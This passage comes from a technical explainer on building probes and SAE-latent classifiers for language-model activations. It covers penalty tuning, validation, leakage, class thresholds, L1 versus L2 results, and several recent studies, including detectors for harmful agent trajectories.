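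A more direct check is whether the derivatives g_j meet the lasso's conditions for a minimum, to within a small error. Mehrafarin and Konstas used a strict check of this kind for their L2 probes, stopping only when no component of the gradient of the total loss exceeded 0.000001.

Unscaled inputs are a common cause of slow convergence. Another is a near-zero penalty on data that the probe can separate perfectly, because the best weights are then very large. Stopping the solver before it converges keeps the weights small, much as a penalty does, so differences between a converged L2 probe and an unconverged L1 probe are partly due to the solvers.

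### Grids and validation

Since the best penalty can vary by orders of magnitude, researchers space the values they try evenly on a logarithmic scale. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values of C from 10^5 to 10^−5, each about 13 times smaller than the one before. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses a penalty of zero and ten others from 10^−4 to 10^4. If the best value lies at one end of the grid, researchers should extend the grid past that end. A second, finer sweep around the best value takes little compute.

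How to validate depends on the number of labels. Kantamneni and colleagues picked the penalty with the highest validation AUC, using these rules:

| Labelled examples | Validation method |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | None; use the AUC on the training examples |
| 4 to 12 | Leave-two-out: train on all but two examples, score those two, repeat for the other pairs |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold: split into six parts, train on five, score the sixth, rotate |
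| More than 128 | One split, 80% for training and 20% for validation |

Leave-two-out cross-validation makes thorough use of scarce labels, but 12 examples form 66 pairs, so testing ten penalties takes 660 fits. The scores are also crude, because a pair has an AUC only if it contains one example of each class, and that AUC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

The rules cause an awkward drop in validation data just above 128 labels. With 128 labels, six-fold validation scores every example, but with 130, the single split leaves only 26 for validation. A linear probe trains quickly once the activations are stored, so a project with a few hundred labels can keep using five or six folds.

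### How selection exaggerates accuracy

Suppose a probe is right 85% of the time and the validation set has 200 reviews. The standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. Another 200 reviews could easily give 83% or 87%.

Suppose the researcher tries ten penalties on each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, and all 420 combinations have a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 92% on the validation set by luck. In practice, probes trained on neighbouring layers or with similar penalties make mostly the same mistakes, so the best score would be closer to 85%. If the 420 combinations varied only as much as ten independent ones, the best would still score about 89%.

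More validation data reduces the problem. Wang and colleagues ran a sweep of similar size, comparing eight penalties on each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, but they had roughly 20,000 validation sentences because they could generate ungrammatical ones automatically. With that many sentences, the standard error at 85% accuracy would be only a quarter of a percentage point.

Choosing between methods by validation score can also favour an overfitted probe. Kantamneni and colleagues used validation AUC to choose between ordinary classifiers and several SAE probes, and noted that each additional SAE probe was another chance to select an overfitted one.

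### The one-standard-error rule

When several penalties score almost equally well, one may score highest only by chance. The one-standard-error rule is to choose the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. With cross-validation, the standard error is the standard deviation of the fold scores divided by the square root of the number of folds.

Here is an invented example for a lasso probe, with a standard error of 0.008 at the best penalty:

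| λ | Mean validation AUC | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.901 | 210 |
| 0.003 | 0.910 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.906 | 45 |
| 0.03 | 0.903 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.871 | 5 |

The best AUC is 0.910, so the cut-off is 0.902. The rule picks λ = 0.03, which uses 18 inputs instead of 120. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a stricter version that selects the sparser probe only if its AUC is within 0.002 of the best. In this example, that version would keep all 120 inputs.

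The one-standard-error rule is useful when a short list of inputs is a goal in itself. If only accuracy matters, it can choose too strong a penalty. All the penalties are scored on the same examples, so the differences between them are usually less noisy than the standard error suggests. With a very small validation set, the standard error may be so large that the rule selects a probe with almost no inputs. The rule also can't choose between layers, because no layer is simpler than another in the way that a probe with 18 inputs is simpler than one with 120.

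### Refitting and testing

Once the settings are fixed, the researcher can retrain the probe on the training and validation sets together. The refit has to repeat every step, including standardisation and any selection of latents. If C stays the same, going from 80% of the data to all of it lowers λ by a fifth, which is much smaller than the steps in most grids.

The researcher then uses the test set once. If they try another layer after a disappointing result, the test set becomes a second validation set. Even with a single use, the measured accuracy has some noise. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 3.6 points with 100 test examples and 0.8 points with 2,000.

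A project with few labels may not want to give up a fixed test set. Nested cross-validation lets every example serve as a test example in turn, and Mehrafarin and Konstas give a clear recipe:

1. Divide the questions into five folds and set one aside.
2. For each of eight penalties from 10^−4 to 10^3, train on three of the other four folds and score the fourth, rotating until each of the four has been scored.
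3. Take the penalty with the highest mean AUC, retrain on all four folds and score the fold set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside.

This takes 165 fits for each task and layer. Each question's score comes from a probe that was neither trained nor tuned on it. The five probes may use different penalties, so the result describes the procedure more than any one probe. To get a single probe for use on other tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the penalty by ordinary cross-validation and refitted on all the questions.

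### Leakage

Leakage means that information from the validation or test examples has influenced the probe. A common cause is selecting features before making the folds.

Selecting latents on the full dataset before cross-validating can inflate a probe's score. Suppose a researcher has 100 reviews, 50 of them labelled positive at random, and 16,384 latents that are pure noise. No probe can do better than 50% on new reviews. The difference between class means for each latent has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, and among so many latents, the 16 largest differences will all be above about 0.65. If the researcher picks these 16 using all 100 reviews and then cross-validates, the latents have been chosen partly because they fit the held-out reviews. A probe that adds up the 16 latents, giving each the sign of its class difference, will score about 90%. Selecting the latents separately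 within each training fold brings the score back to about 50%.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* has a milder, easily missed form of leakage. It ranks features using the whole training split, then uses a fifth of that split to choose the penalty. The validation scores are therefore likely to be too high, which may favour weaker penalties, but neither step uses the test examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leak of test data, since they used test AUC to decide how many latents to use and which SAEs to study. They relied on trends across many datasets, so they are unlikely to have fitted much noise, and any bias from this choice would have helped the SAE probes. Their choice of layer favours the ordinary probes instead, because they used the layer where those probes did best.

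Even with a clean split, a probe can still use a shortcut. In the chain-of-thought data, copying an early token's activation succeeded more often than copying a late one, so a probe could score well just by detecting a token's position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among tokens at the same position and retrained the probe. The mean AUC for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 29 fell from 0.84 to 0.55, so position explained little of the result.

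### Class imbalance and the threshold

Since AUC does not depend on the threshold, the researcher can choose the other settings first and the threshold last. A threshold of 0.5 is rarely right when one class is rare. Researchers often train on equal numbers of positives and negatives, or use scikit-learn's "balanced" option, which gives the rarer class more weight in the loss. The resulting probabilities are correct only if half of the examples in use are also positive. If the true share is π, the total z needs a correction:

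corrected z = z + log(π / (1 − π))

In the Llama data of Mehrafarin and Konstas, 17% of examples are positive, so the correction is −1.6 and a probe score of 0.5 becomes a corrected probability of 0.17.

The threshold should also depend on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm and the probe's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. But penalties shrink the weights and pull the probabilities towards the middle, so choosing the threshold from validation scores is safer. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* sets it so that the probe flags at most 5% of harmless validation prompts. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of both error rates, with the most weight on false alarms, and tested the result on different kinds of prompts from those used to set the threshold.

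A 5% false-alarm rate can be far too high when few messages are harmful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and the probe catches 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Setting a stricter limit requires more harmless validation messages, because with only 100, a 1% limit depends on a single message.

Sometimes there are too few positive examples for a validation set. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on between 1 and 10 positive emails and fixed C at 1 in advance. For their five best types of probe, adding 1,750 negatives raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, compared with using equal numbers of each class. For the logistic regressions, part of this gain could come from a weaker penalty, because with C fixed, λ falls from 0.5 with one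 email of each class to about 0.0006 with one positive and 1,750 negatives.

### Checklist

- Group related examples, then split.
- Fix the list of layers, poolings and penalties before looking at any results.
- Fit the standardisation and select features inside each training fold.
- Convert C to λ before comparing across sample sizes.
- Check convergence, and extend the grid if the best penalty is at its edge.
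- Report how many combinations the search covered.
- Set the threshold on validation scores, at the class balance expected in use.
- Refit with every step repeated, and run the test set once.

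## Does an L1 penalty make probes on raw activations more accurate?

An L1 penalty seems to make little difference to the accuracy of probes on raw activations. Tillman and Mossing saw no difference in performance when they varied the type of penalty in their GPT-4o probes. Other experiments show that a probe can use a small share of the coordinates and lose little accuracy.

In papers on sparse probes, the sparse and ordinary probes often differ in more than sparsity. A sparse probe may score higher because it ignores irrelevant inputs, or because it uses activations from many layers while the ordinary probe uses one. Some papers claim only that the sparse probe needs fewer inputs for about the same score. To isolate the effect of sparsity, an experiment must use the same activations and change only the penalty or the number of inputs.

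### Sparse probes on neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained k-sparse probes, which use at most k inputs, to detect over 100 features of text, such as whether it is in French. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The inputs were neurons, the values inside each MLP just after its non-linear step, rather than residual stream coordinates.

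Finding the best k neurons by brute force is impractical, because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues used a shortcut:

1. Keep the neurons with the largest difference between class means.
2. Train a probe on them and keep the neurons with the largest absolute weights.
3. Retrain on those neurons and repeat with a smaller k, going from 256 down to 1.

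For small k, they also used a slower method that finds the best possible set among the neurons kept in step 1. With both methods, they fitted a new logistic regression to the chosen neurons, so the scores reflect the choice of neurons and not the shrinkage that a lasso would add.

How accuracy changed with k, the number of neurons a probe used, depended on the feature. For the language of a text or the programming language of a file, the researchers found single neurons in the middle layers that were active almost only in the right context. Detecting the phrase "social security" took more than one neuron. Three neurons in the same layer each also responded to unrelated phrases, but their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. Across such two-word phrases, the probes' test loss fell as k grew, until adding neurons stopped helping. This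 is evidence that a probe can match its best accuracy with few inputs, but it doesn't show that a sparse probe is more accurate than a dense one.

A single neuron can also score highly because the test is easy. Many single neurons seemed to detect a two-word phrase almost perfectly when the negative examples contained only one of the two words. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of other phrases.

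Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons matter. They multiplied the activations by a random matrix and trained k-sparse probes on the resulting mixtures. These probes generally had a higher loss than probes trained on the neurons themselves. They had reason to expect sparsity in the MLP neurons but not in the residual stream, because the MLP's non-linearity acts on each neuron separately, much as σ acts on each latent.

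### Ten coordinates for grammaticality

In their work on detecting ungrammatical sentences, Wang and colleagues applied a lasso to the residual stream. They joined the last-token activations from all layers into one vector, which has about 150,000 entries for Gemma 2 9B. They adjusted the L1 penalty until 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the weights were non-zero, then trained a new L2-penalised probe on the coordinates with non-zero weights.

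At 0.01%, about ten coordinates remain, from 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 16 in Gemma 2 9B. Wang and colleagues report that probes on even this few coordinates worked well. As a baseline, they trained probes on 30 random sets of coordinates of the same size. Probes on the lasso-selected coordinates did better, and the gap grew as the sets became smaller. But the random sets also did reasonably well, which suggests that information about grammaticality is spread widely through the model.

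Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether L1 improves accuracy, because they compared the lasso's coordinates with random ones rather than with the natural baseline, an L2 probe on a single layer. That probe had an AUC between about 0.72 and 0.79, depending on the model, on BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is ungrammatical. Comparing the lasso with this probe wouldn't isolate the effect of L1 either, because the lasso could select coordinates from every layer.

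The lasso selected coordinates from many layers, with an especially large share from the last one, although the single-layer probes were most accurate in the middle layers. Part of the reason may be that activations tend to be larger in later layers, which gives those layers an advantage under an L1 penalty unless the inputs are standardised. Wang and colleagues describe standardising the inputs of their single-layer probes but not those of the lasso.

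### Why a few coordinates can be enough

It may seem odd that ten coordinates work when the signal is spread over thousands. The explanation probably lies in the noise. Take a probe with 3,584 inputs and an AUC of 0.92, and suppose that we keep only some of the inputs. The table shows three invented cases, each with normally distributed noise and the best possible weights:

| Coordinates kept | Signal in one coordinate | Signal spread evenly, independent noise | Signal spread evenly, partly shared noise |
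|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 72 (2%) | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3,584 (all) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The AUC in each case is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, in standard deviations. With independent noise, every coordinate adds new evidence, so keeping k of them gives

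s = 2 × √(k / 3,584)

and 2% of the coordinates keep only 14% of the separation. In the last column, the classes are 2 apart on every coordinate. The noise on each coordinate has a part common to all of them, with variance 1, and a part of its own, with variance 10. Averaging k coordinates then gives

s = 2 / √(1 + 10/k)

After a few dozen coordinates, the separate noise has mostly averaged out, but adding more coordinates cannot remove the common noise. In this case, 72 coordinates picked at random work as well as any other 72.

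Wang and colleagues' results look like a mixture of the first and last cases. Randomly chosen coordinates work, as they would with shared noise, but some coordinates are better than others, and the choice matters most when the probe can keep only a few.

Shared noise also explains how a lasso can find a short list of good inputs without improving accuracy. In the last column, the probe that uses every input is still slightly more accurate. The short list is somewhat arbitrary, because many other lists would give about the same accuracy.

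A removal experiment shows this kind of redundancy, although with different inputs. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, trained an L1 probe to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Its inputs were one number per attention head (the units that decide which earlier tokens to draw on), measuring how far the head's attention was from uniform. On trivia questions with Llama 3.2 3B, the probe had an AUC of 0.858. van Dijk then removed the heads with the largest weights:

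| Heads removed | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.858 |
| Top 5 | 0.857 |
| Top 10 | 0.853 |
| Top 20 | 0.862 |
| Top 50 | 0.872 |

Removing 50 of the heads that the lasso selected raised the AUC slightly, so the remaining heads evidently carried much of the same information.

### Two per cent of the dimensions

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) comes closest to testing L1 selection against no selection. Jiao and Anderson used activations from Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to build detectors for harmful agent trajectories, which are records of the steps a language model takes when it carries out a task with tools.

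Their method trains an L1 probe on each layer and ranks the coordinates by absolute weight. It then keeps the smallest set that makes up a chosen share, η, of the total absolute weight. For example, if the weights are 5, 3, 1 and 1, η = 0.8 keeps the first two. The coordinates kept from each layer are joined into one vector. A final classifier with an L2 penalty computes the score from this vector, so the L1 penalty is used only to select the classifier's inputs.

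To measure the effect of the selection, Jiao and Anderson took their best single configuration for each model, varied η and retrained the final classifier each time. They also trained a control that kept every dimension. The scores are macro-F1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive examples that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

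Macro-F1 averages the F1 for the harmful class and the F1 for the safe class. Compared with the best η, the differences in percentage points were:

| Inputs to the final classifier | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best η | 0 | 0 |
| Every dimension | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| About 2% of dimensions (2.0% and 2.3%) | −1.3 | −1.4 |

The middle row depends on an ambiguous sentence in the paper, which puts the control, the full set, 0.7 and 0.9 points below "that result". The phrase most naturally means the best setting. If so, the best setting beats the full set by less than a point, and keeping only 2% is about half a point worse than keeping the full set. If the phrase means the 2% setting instead, that setting beats the full set by 0.7 and 0.9 points, and the best setting beats the full set by 2.0 and 2.3.

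Even the smaller gain may somewhat overstate the benefit of selection. The best η was the highest-scoring of several settings, so its score probably includes some luck. Jiao and Anderson also held the other settings fixed when they varied η. They had chosen the final classifier's penalty for a selected set of inputs, and the much larger full set might have needed a stronger one. The 95% intervals on their complete multi-layer detectors are about ±1.7 points, although comparing two classifiers on the same trajectories is more precise than that. The order is the same on both models, which makes pure chance less likely.

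With independent noise, keeping only 2% of the coordinates would have ruined the detector, as in the second case above. The loss was small, so the activations are highly redundant, a few coordinates carry most of the signal, or both.

### The benefit of using many layers

Jiao and Anderson also give results that show how easily the benefit of many layers could pass for a benefit of L1. Their mean macro-F1 scores over six benchmarks were:

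| Detector | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One L2 probe on one layer | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Average of several L2 probes | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| Multi-layer detector with L1 selection | 86.2 | 85.4 |

Averaging a few ordinary L2 probes, which can come from different layers, could give a researcher most of the sparse method's accuracy gain without any L1 penalty. It gains 4.7 and 3.5 points over the first row, compared with 5.5 and 3.8 for the sparse method in the last row. The remaining 0.8 and 0.3 points aren't all due to L1, because the multi-layer detector can also use small neural networks as its final classifiers.

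### Is there much left for a penalty to gain?

The effect of L2 strength on a probe's accuracy is indirect evidence of how much the penalty matters, though it doesn't test L1 itself. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in TabPFNv2, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The study trained L2 probes on the same stored activations for 45 datasets, changing only C, the inverse of the penalty strength. At every layer, the mean accuracy at C = 1 was within 0.012 of the mean at C = 0.1 and at C = 10.

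So making the penalty ten times stronger or weaker changed the average by about one percentage point at most. This is weak evidence about language models, and the changes can be larger on a few of the 45 datasets. The comparison also doesn't test L1, which rests on a different assumption about where the signal lies. But the result is consistent with the null result from GPT-4o and the small differences in the agent experiment.

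### When L1 should help

In theory, L1 helps most when labels are scarce, most inputs are irrelevant and the signal lies in a few coordinates. The experiments on the residual stream meet these conditions only in part. Wang and colleagues had about 80,000 training sentences, and Jiao and Anderson had about 7,600 training trajectories. Both had many inputs to choose from, but neither was as short of labels as a project with 300 reviews would be. Probes on random coordinates also worked well for grammaticality, which suggests that the signal isn't confined to a few coordinates. In MLP neurons the signal is more concentrated, which is probably why Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probes worked so well there.

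*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trains a probe with 8,192 inputs on only 100 labelled examples. The probe uses the activation just before a model starts its answer to predict whether the answer will "derail", the paper's term for one kind of response to prompts about conflicting values. It has an L2 penalty, chosen by nested cross-validation. To estimate what the procedure would score by chance, the researchers shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure 200 times for each layer. This guards against mistaking overfitting for a real signal, but it doesn't show whether L1 would have done better.

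A single dataset of 100 examples is too small to show whether an L1 penalty improves accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, far more than the differences in the agent experiment. A better test would be to draw many training sets of 100 examples from a large labelled dataset, fit an L1 and an L2 probe to each set, tune both in the same way and score them on the thousands of remaining examples. Averaging the difference over many draws would reveal even a one-point gain, and repeating the test with 300, 1,000 and 10,000 training examples would show at what size any gain disappears.

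In the same experiment, the researcher could check whether L1 benefits from the original coordinates by applying one random rotation to all the activations and refitting both probes. Without standardisation, the L2 probe's predictions stay the same. If the L1 probe gets worse, the original coordinates held a sparse signal that the rotation spread out. If it does just as well, any advantage over L2 must have come from something else, such as better tuning.

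For now, L2 is a sensible default for raw activations, but L1 and the elastic net are worth adding to the validation sweep when labels are scarce. Using fewer inputs is a weak reason to choose them, because it saves almost no computation and single residual-stream coordinates rarely have a clear meaning.

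## How are sparse autoencoder features turned into a classifier?

Researchers usually build a classifier from SAE latents without changing the SAE. They select the latents whose average values differ most between the two classes, then fit a logistic regression to them.

### The standard recipe

Applied to film reviews, the version that Kantamneni and colleagues used goes as follows:

1. Run the language model over the labelled reviews and store the last token's activation at one layer.
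2. Pass each activation through the SAE's encoder to get its latents.
3. On the training reviews only, rank the latents by the difference between class means.
4. Keep the k latents with the largest differences.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those k latents.
6. Choose the penalty by validation AUC, then test the probe once.

If n₁ training reviews are positive and n₀ are negative, the score for latent j in step 3 is

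d_j = | (1/n₁) Σ f_j(x_i) over positive reviews − (1/n₀) Σ f_j(x_i) over negative reviews |

A researcher can also tune k on the validation reviews. Kantamneni and colleagues chose 16 for probes that are easy to read and 128 for accuracy.

The formula compares raw values, so it favours latents that take large values. Suppose one latent averages 30 on positive reviews and 26 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 10. Another is 5 on 60% of positive reviews and zero on all other reviews. The first latent scores 4 and the second only 3, although the second is much better evidence of a positive review. Dividing each latent by its standard deviation before ranking would make the scores 0.4 and 1.3.

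An L1 penalty could choose among all the latents without a ranking, but Kantamneni and colleagues used a shortlist because they expected a few latents to hold the concept. A shortlist also leaves fewer weights to fit. However, the ranking scores each latent separately, so several near-copies of one latent can fill the shortlist. The L1 penalty can then drop the copies, but it can't select a useful latent that the ranking left out, such as one ranked 17th when k is 16.

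### Are latents better inputs than coordinates?

Early evidence for latents as classifier inputs came from a test of SAE quality. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, collected 61 yes-or-no labelling tasks, including sentiment and language identification. For each task, they fitted a separate logistic regression to every latent and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy:

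minimise over j, w and b: the cross-entropy of sigmoid(w × z_j + b)

In GPT-2 small, the best latent did substantially better than the best single coordinate of the residual stream. Latents also did better than coordinates in GPT-4. The scores improved during SAE training, even though it used no labels.

Here z_j is the latent's value before the non-linear step σ, so it is a linear function of the activation x. Each of these classifiers is therefore a linear probe on x whose direction the SAE fixed in advance. The result means that some SAE directions match human labels better than any coordinate axis does.

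The SAE also had more candidate directions, but that probably explains little of the gap. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, and one of the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on it had 131,072 latents. If all the directions were random, the best of 768 would typically have a cosine of about 0.12 with a given target direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), and the best of 131,072 would have a cosine of about 0.16.

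The test supports using latents as a basis for sparse classifiers, which are limited to one or a few inputs. It does not show that latents are better than an ordinary probe on raw activations. Such a probe can combine all 768 coordinates, so with enough labels it can find the same direction as any of these one-latent classifiers, or a better one.

### Using every latent

The most favourable results for SAE probes come from a method that doesn't shortlist features. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and 9B-IT, the version of the 9B model trained to follow instructions. For each model, they chose SAEs with an L0 close to 100 at an early, a middle and a late layer.

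They added up each latent over all n tokens of a text, then turned the sum into a 0 or a 1:

F_j = Σ f_j(x_t) over tokens t = 1 to n

input j = 1 if F_j > 1, otherwise 0

A logistic regression with an L2 penalty then used all the latents, and five-fold cross-validation measured its macro-F1.

The text tasks included toxic messages in five languages, attempts to "jailbreak" a model (trick it into ignoring its rules), unsafe instructions, questions about elections and stances on abortion. Three other tasks had many classes, including one with 77 kinds of banking query. The two main baselines were a probe on the last token's raw activation and TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives less weight to words that are common across all the texts.

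The binarised latents beat both baselines on average, with macro-F1 above 0.8. Middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones, and the two 9B models averaged above 0.85. But the comparison gave the SAE an advantage, because the latents came from every token while the raw activation came from only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues make the same objection.

The advantage is also hard to find in the detailed toxicity scores, which appear to include classifiers trained on one language and tested on another. These are the macro-F1 scores on the original texts:

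| Model | Layer | All latents | Ten latents | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 9 | 0.759 | 0.72 | 0.772 |
| 9B | 20 | 0.794 | 0.76 | 0.792 |
| 9B | 31 | 0.766 | 0.79 | 0.765 |
| 9B-IT | 9 | 0.754 | 0.72 | 0.755 |
| 9B-IT | 20 | 0.784 | 0.74 | 0.770 |
| 9B-IT | 31 | 0.751 | 0.77 | 0.755 |

The full set of latents and the raw activation both average 0.768. In a separate comparison that varied the amount of training data, Gallifant and colleagues report a clearer lead for the latents, with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations.

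The "ten latents" column uses the ranking by class means. The paper contradicts itself on this method: it says the method consistently lags behind the full set, but later says it has the higher average. In the table, the ten latents do worse at layers 9 and 20 and better at layer 31. Using 20 or 50 latents gives the same scores to two decimal places.

Classifiers trained on English toxicity data scored 15% to 20% lower on Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained on those languages. The 20 most important latents also differed between languages, and the overlap with English (shared latents as a fraction of all latents on either list) was often only 0.06 to 0.26.

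### Predicting a larger model's mistakes

Gallifant and colleagues also used latents from Gemma 2 2B to predict whether Gemma 2 9B-IT had answered factual questions correctly. 9B-IT answered the questions, some of them with a passage to consult, and GPT-4o-mini marked each answer right or wrong. They then ran 2B on the same questions and trained a logistic regression on its latents to predict those marks. They describe this as a transfer from 2B to 9B-IT, though no classifier moves from one model to the other.

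Macro-F1 was above 0.8 with the correct passage. Removing the passage or swapping its facts lowered it by about 20%. The 2B model's latents worked nearly as well as 9B-IT's own, and sometimes better, while raw activations generally did worse.

This would be useful for monitoring, since the smaller model needs less compute. But a classifier could score well even if the 2B model represents nothing about 9B-IT, because some questions are hard for any model and the classifier could be detecting signs of difficulty in the text.

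In a preliminary test, Gallifant and colleagues applied the text-trained SAEs to PaliGemma 2, a related model that also accepts images. On photographs of everyday objects, flowers and Indian dishes, summing and binarising again worked best overall among the SAE settings they tried.

### How much do the settings matter?

The effect of SAE width depends on how many latents the classifier uses:

| Experiment | Latents used | Effect of a wider SAE |
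|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Best single latent | Generally better |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Top k by class means | Little change |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All of them | Worse |

A likely explanation is that a wider SAE has more specialised latents, which helps when the classifier can use only one. When the classifier uses all of them, a wider SAE adds mostly irrelevant inputs, and an L2 penalty works poorly when many inputs are irrelevant. The decline that Gallifant and colleagues saw was steepest without binarisation.

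A higher L0 helps up to a point. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents gave better probes at every width, probably because their reconstruction error was smaller. They used the highest L0 available. Gao and colleagues found that one-latent scores rose with L0 and then fell. In GPT-2 small, scores were worse at an L0 of 512, where many latents were active on a large share of tokens and no longer corresponded to anything specific.

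Kantamneni and colleagues also got a higher average AUC with a larger k, which suggests that many of their 113 concepts are spread over more than a few latents. The design of the SAE made less difference. They compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 on Gemma 2 2B, and newer ones did slightly better, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

Pooling latents across tokens matters more. On 60 of their datasets, taking each latent's maximum over all tokens raised the share of tasks on which the SAE probe beat the last-token baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. Part of that gain came from giving the SAE probe more of the text, since the share fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation probes could use attention pooling.

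Binarising helped Gallifant and colleagues but made no significant difference for Kantamneni and colleagues, probably because only the first group summed latents over tokens. These sums grow with the length of the text. A latent with a value of 2 on every token sums to 40 in a 20-token review and 1,000 in a 500-token one, and binarising turns both into 1. Last-token latents don't grow with length in this way. Binarising sums doesn't remove the effect of length entirely, since a latent with a value of 0.2 on six tokens sums to 1.2, which also becomes 1.

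The choice of layer may affect SAE probes more than ordinary probes. A comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that using one layer for every task is unfair to SAE probes. A concept might have its own latent at layer 12 but be spread over hundreds at layer 20. A probe limited to 16 latents would do badly at layer 20, while a raw-activation probe could still combine all the activation's coordinates. Researchers could test this by choosing the layer separately for each task and each kind of probe.

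### A small worked example

An informal online demonstration by a newcomer to the field illustrates such a classifier with 64 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence is about AI or computers and the other is about a human or mechanical counterpart, such as "Neural networks learn patterns from data" and "Students learn patterns from textbooks". The classifier's inputs are the last-token latents from layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B.

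The ranking step differed slightly from the standard recipe by using the F-score from analysis of variance. This score compares the difference between class means with the variation within each class, so a latent can't rank highly just because its values are large. The top 2,000 of about 16,000 latents were the inputs to an elastic net. Five-fold cross-validation selected a pure L1 penalty, which kept 82 latents.

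The classifier was right on 100% of the training sentences and 88.5% of the validation sentences. Precision was 91.7% (11/12) and recall was 84.6% (11/13). The post doesn't give the number of validation sentences, but 13 AI sentences and 13 others would fit these scores and make up about a fifth of the 128 sentences. The classifier would then have found 11 of the 13 AI sentences and wrongly flagged one other, for 23 correct out of 26.

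If that reconstruction is right, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from about 71% to 96%. The perfect training score adds little evidence that the classifier works, since 82 weights can easily overfit about 100 sentences. The 88.5% accuracy would also be too high if the F-score ranking used the validation sentences.

The list of latents is easy to read, but some of its weights are hard to believe. The largest weight is on a latent automatically described as "references to innovation and technology development", while a latent for artificial intelligence ranks only twelfth. A latent for fortune cookies and superstitions has one of the larger negative weights, which count against AI. That may be an accident of a small sample, or the automatic description may be wrong. The post suggests deleting such latents by hand, which is possible with 82 named inputs. A researcher who does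 this should test the edited classifier on new sentences, because cross-validation selected the unedited version.

### Training the SAE with labels

In the methods above, labels affect only which latents are chosen and how they are weighted. Two newer methods use labels while training the SAE, so that it learns latents suited to the task.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, introduced ClassifSAE to explain a language model that already classifies sentences. They trained a new SAE for each model and task on the task's own sentences, which takes roughly 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Its loss has three parts:

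loss = λ₁ × reconstruction loss + λ₂ × classification loss + λ₃ × activation-rate loss

The classification loss is the cross-entropy of a small classifier that uses only a chosen group of latents. Training it together with the SAE pushes task-relevant information into that group, while the other latents help with reconstruction. The activation-rate loss penalises latents that are active on too many sentences. With a target rate of 10% and a batch of 500 sentences, each latent can be active on up to 50 sentences without a penalty. If a latent is active on 80, the loss adds up its 30 smallest non-zero activations.

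ClassifSAE's classification loss uses the language model's own predictions as labels. If the model misclassifies a negative review as positive, ClassifSAE learns from the label "positive". Its scores therefore measure how well it explains the model's decisions, which may be wrong.

Le Bail and colleagues tested it on news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment, with seven language models and 20 latents per task. Each cell gives the score for an ordinary SAE trained on the same sentences, then for ClassifSAE, averaged over the four datasets:

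| Language model | Predictions preserved | Predictions flipped | Similarity of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.4% → 97.7% | 2.0% → 9.9% | 0.31 → 0.45 |
| Pythia 1B | 98.1% → 95.9% | 4.3% → 14.9% | 0.22 → 0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 94.5% → 97.1% | 9.0% → 12.0% | 0.15 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9% → 96.4% | 16.0% → 17.6% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

"Predictions preserved" is the share of sentences on which the model gives the same answer when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activation. "Predictions flipped" is how often removing one latent changes the answer on sentences where that latent is active. The last column uses a separate model to measure the similarity between sentences that activate the same latent. This similarity rose for all seven language models, so the latents became more coherent. The gains in the other two columns were less consistent. HI-Concept, an earlier method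 that trains directly for influence on the model's answers, flipped more predictions in most of the models.

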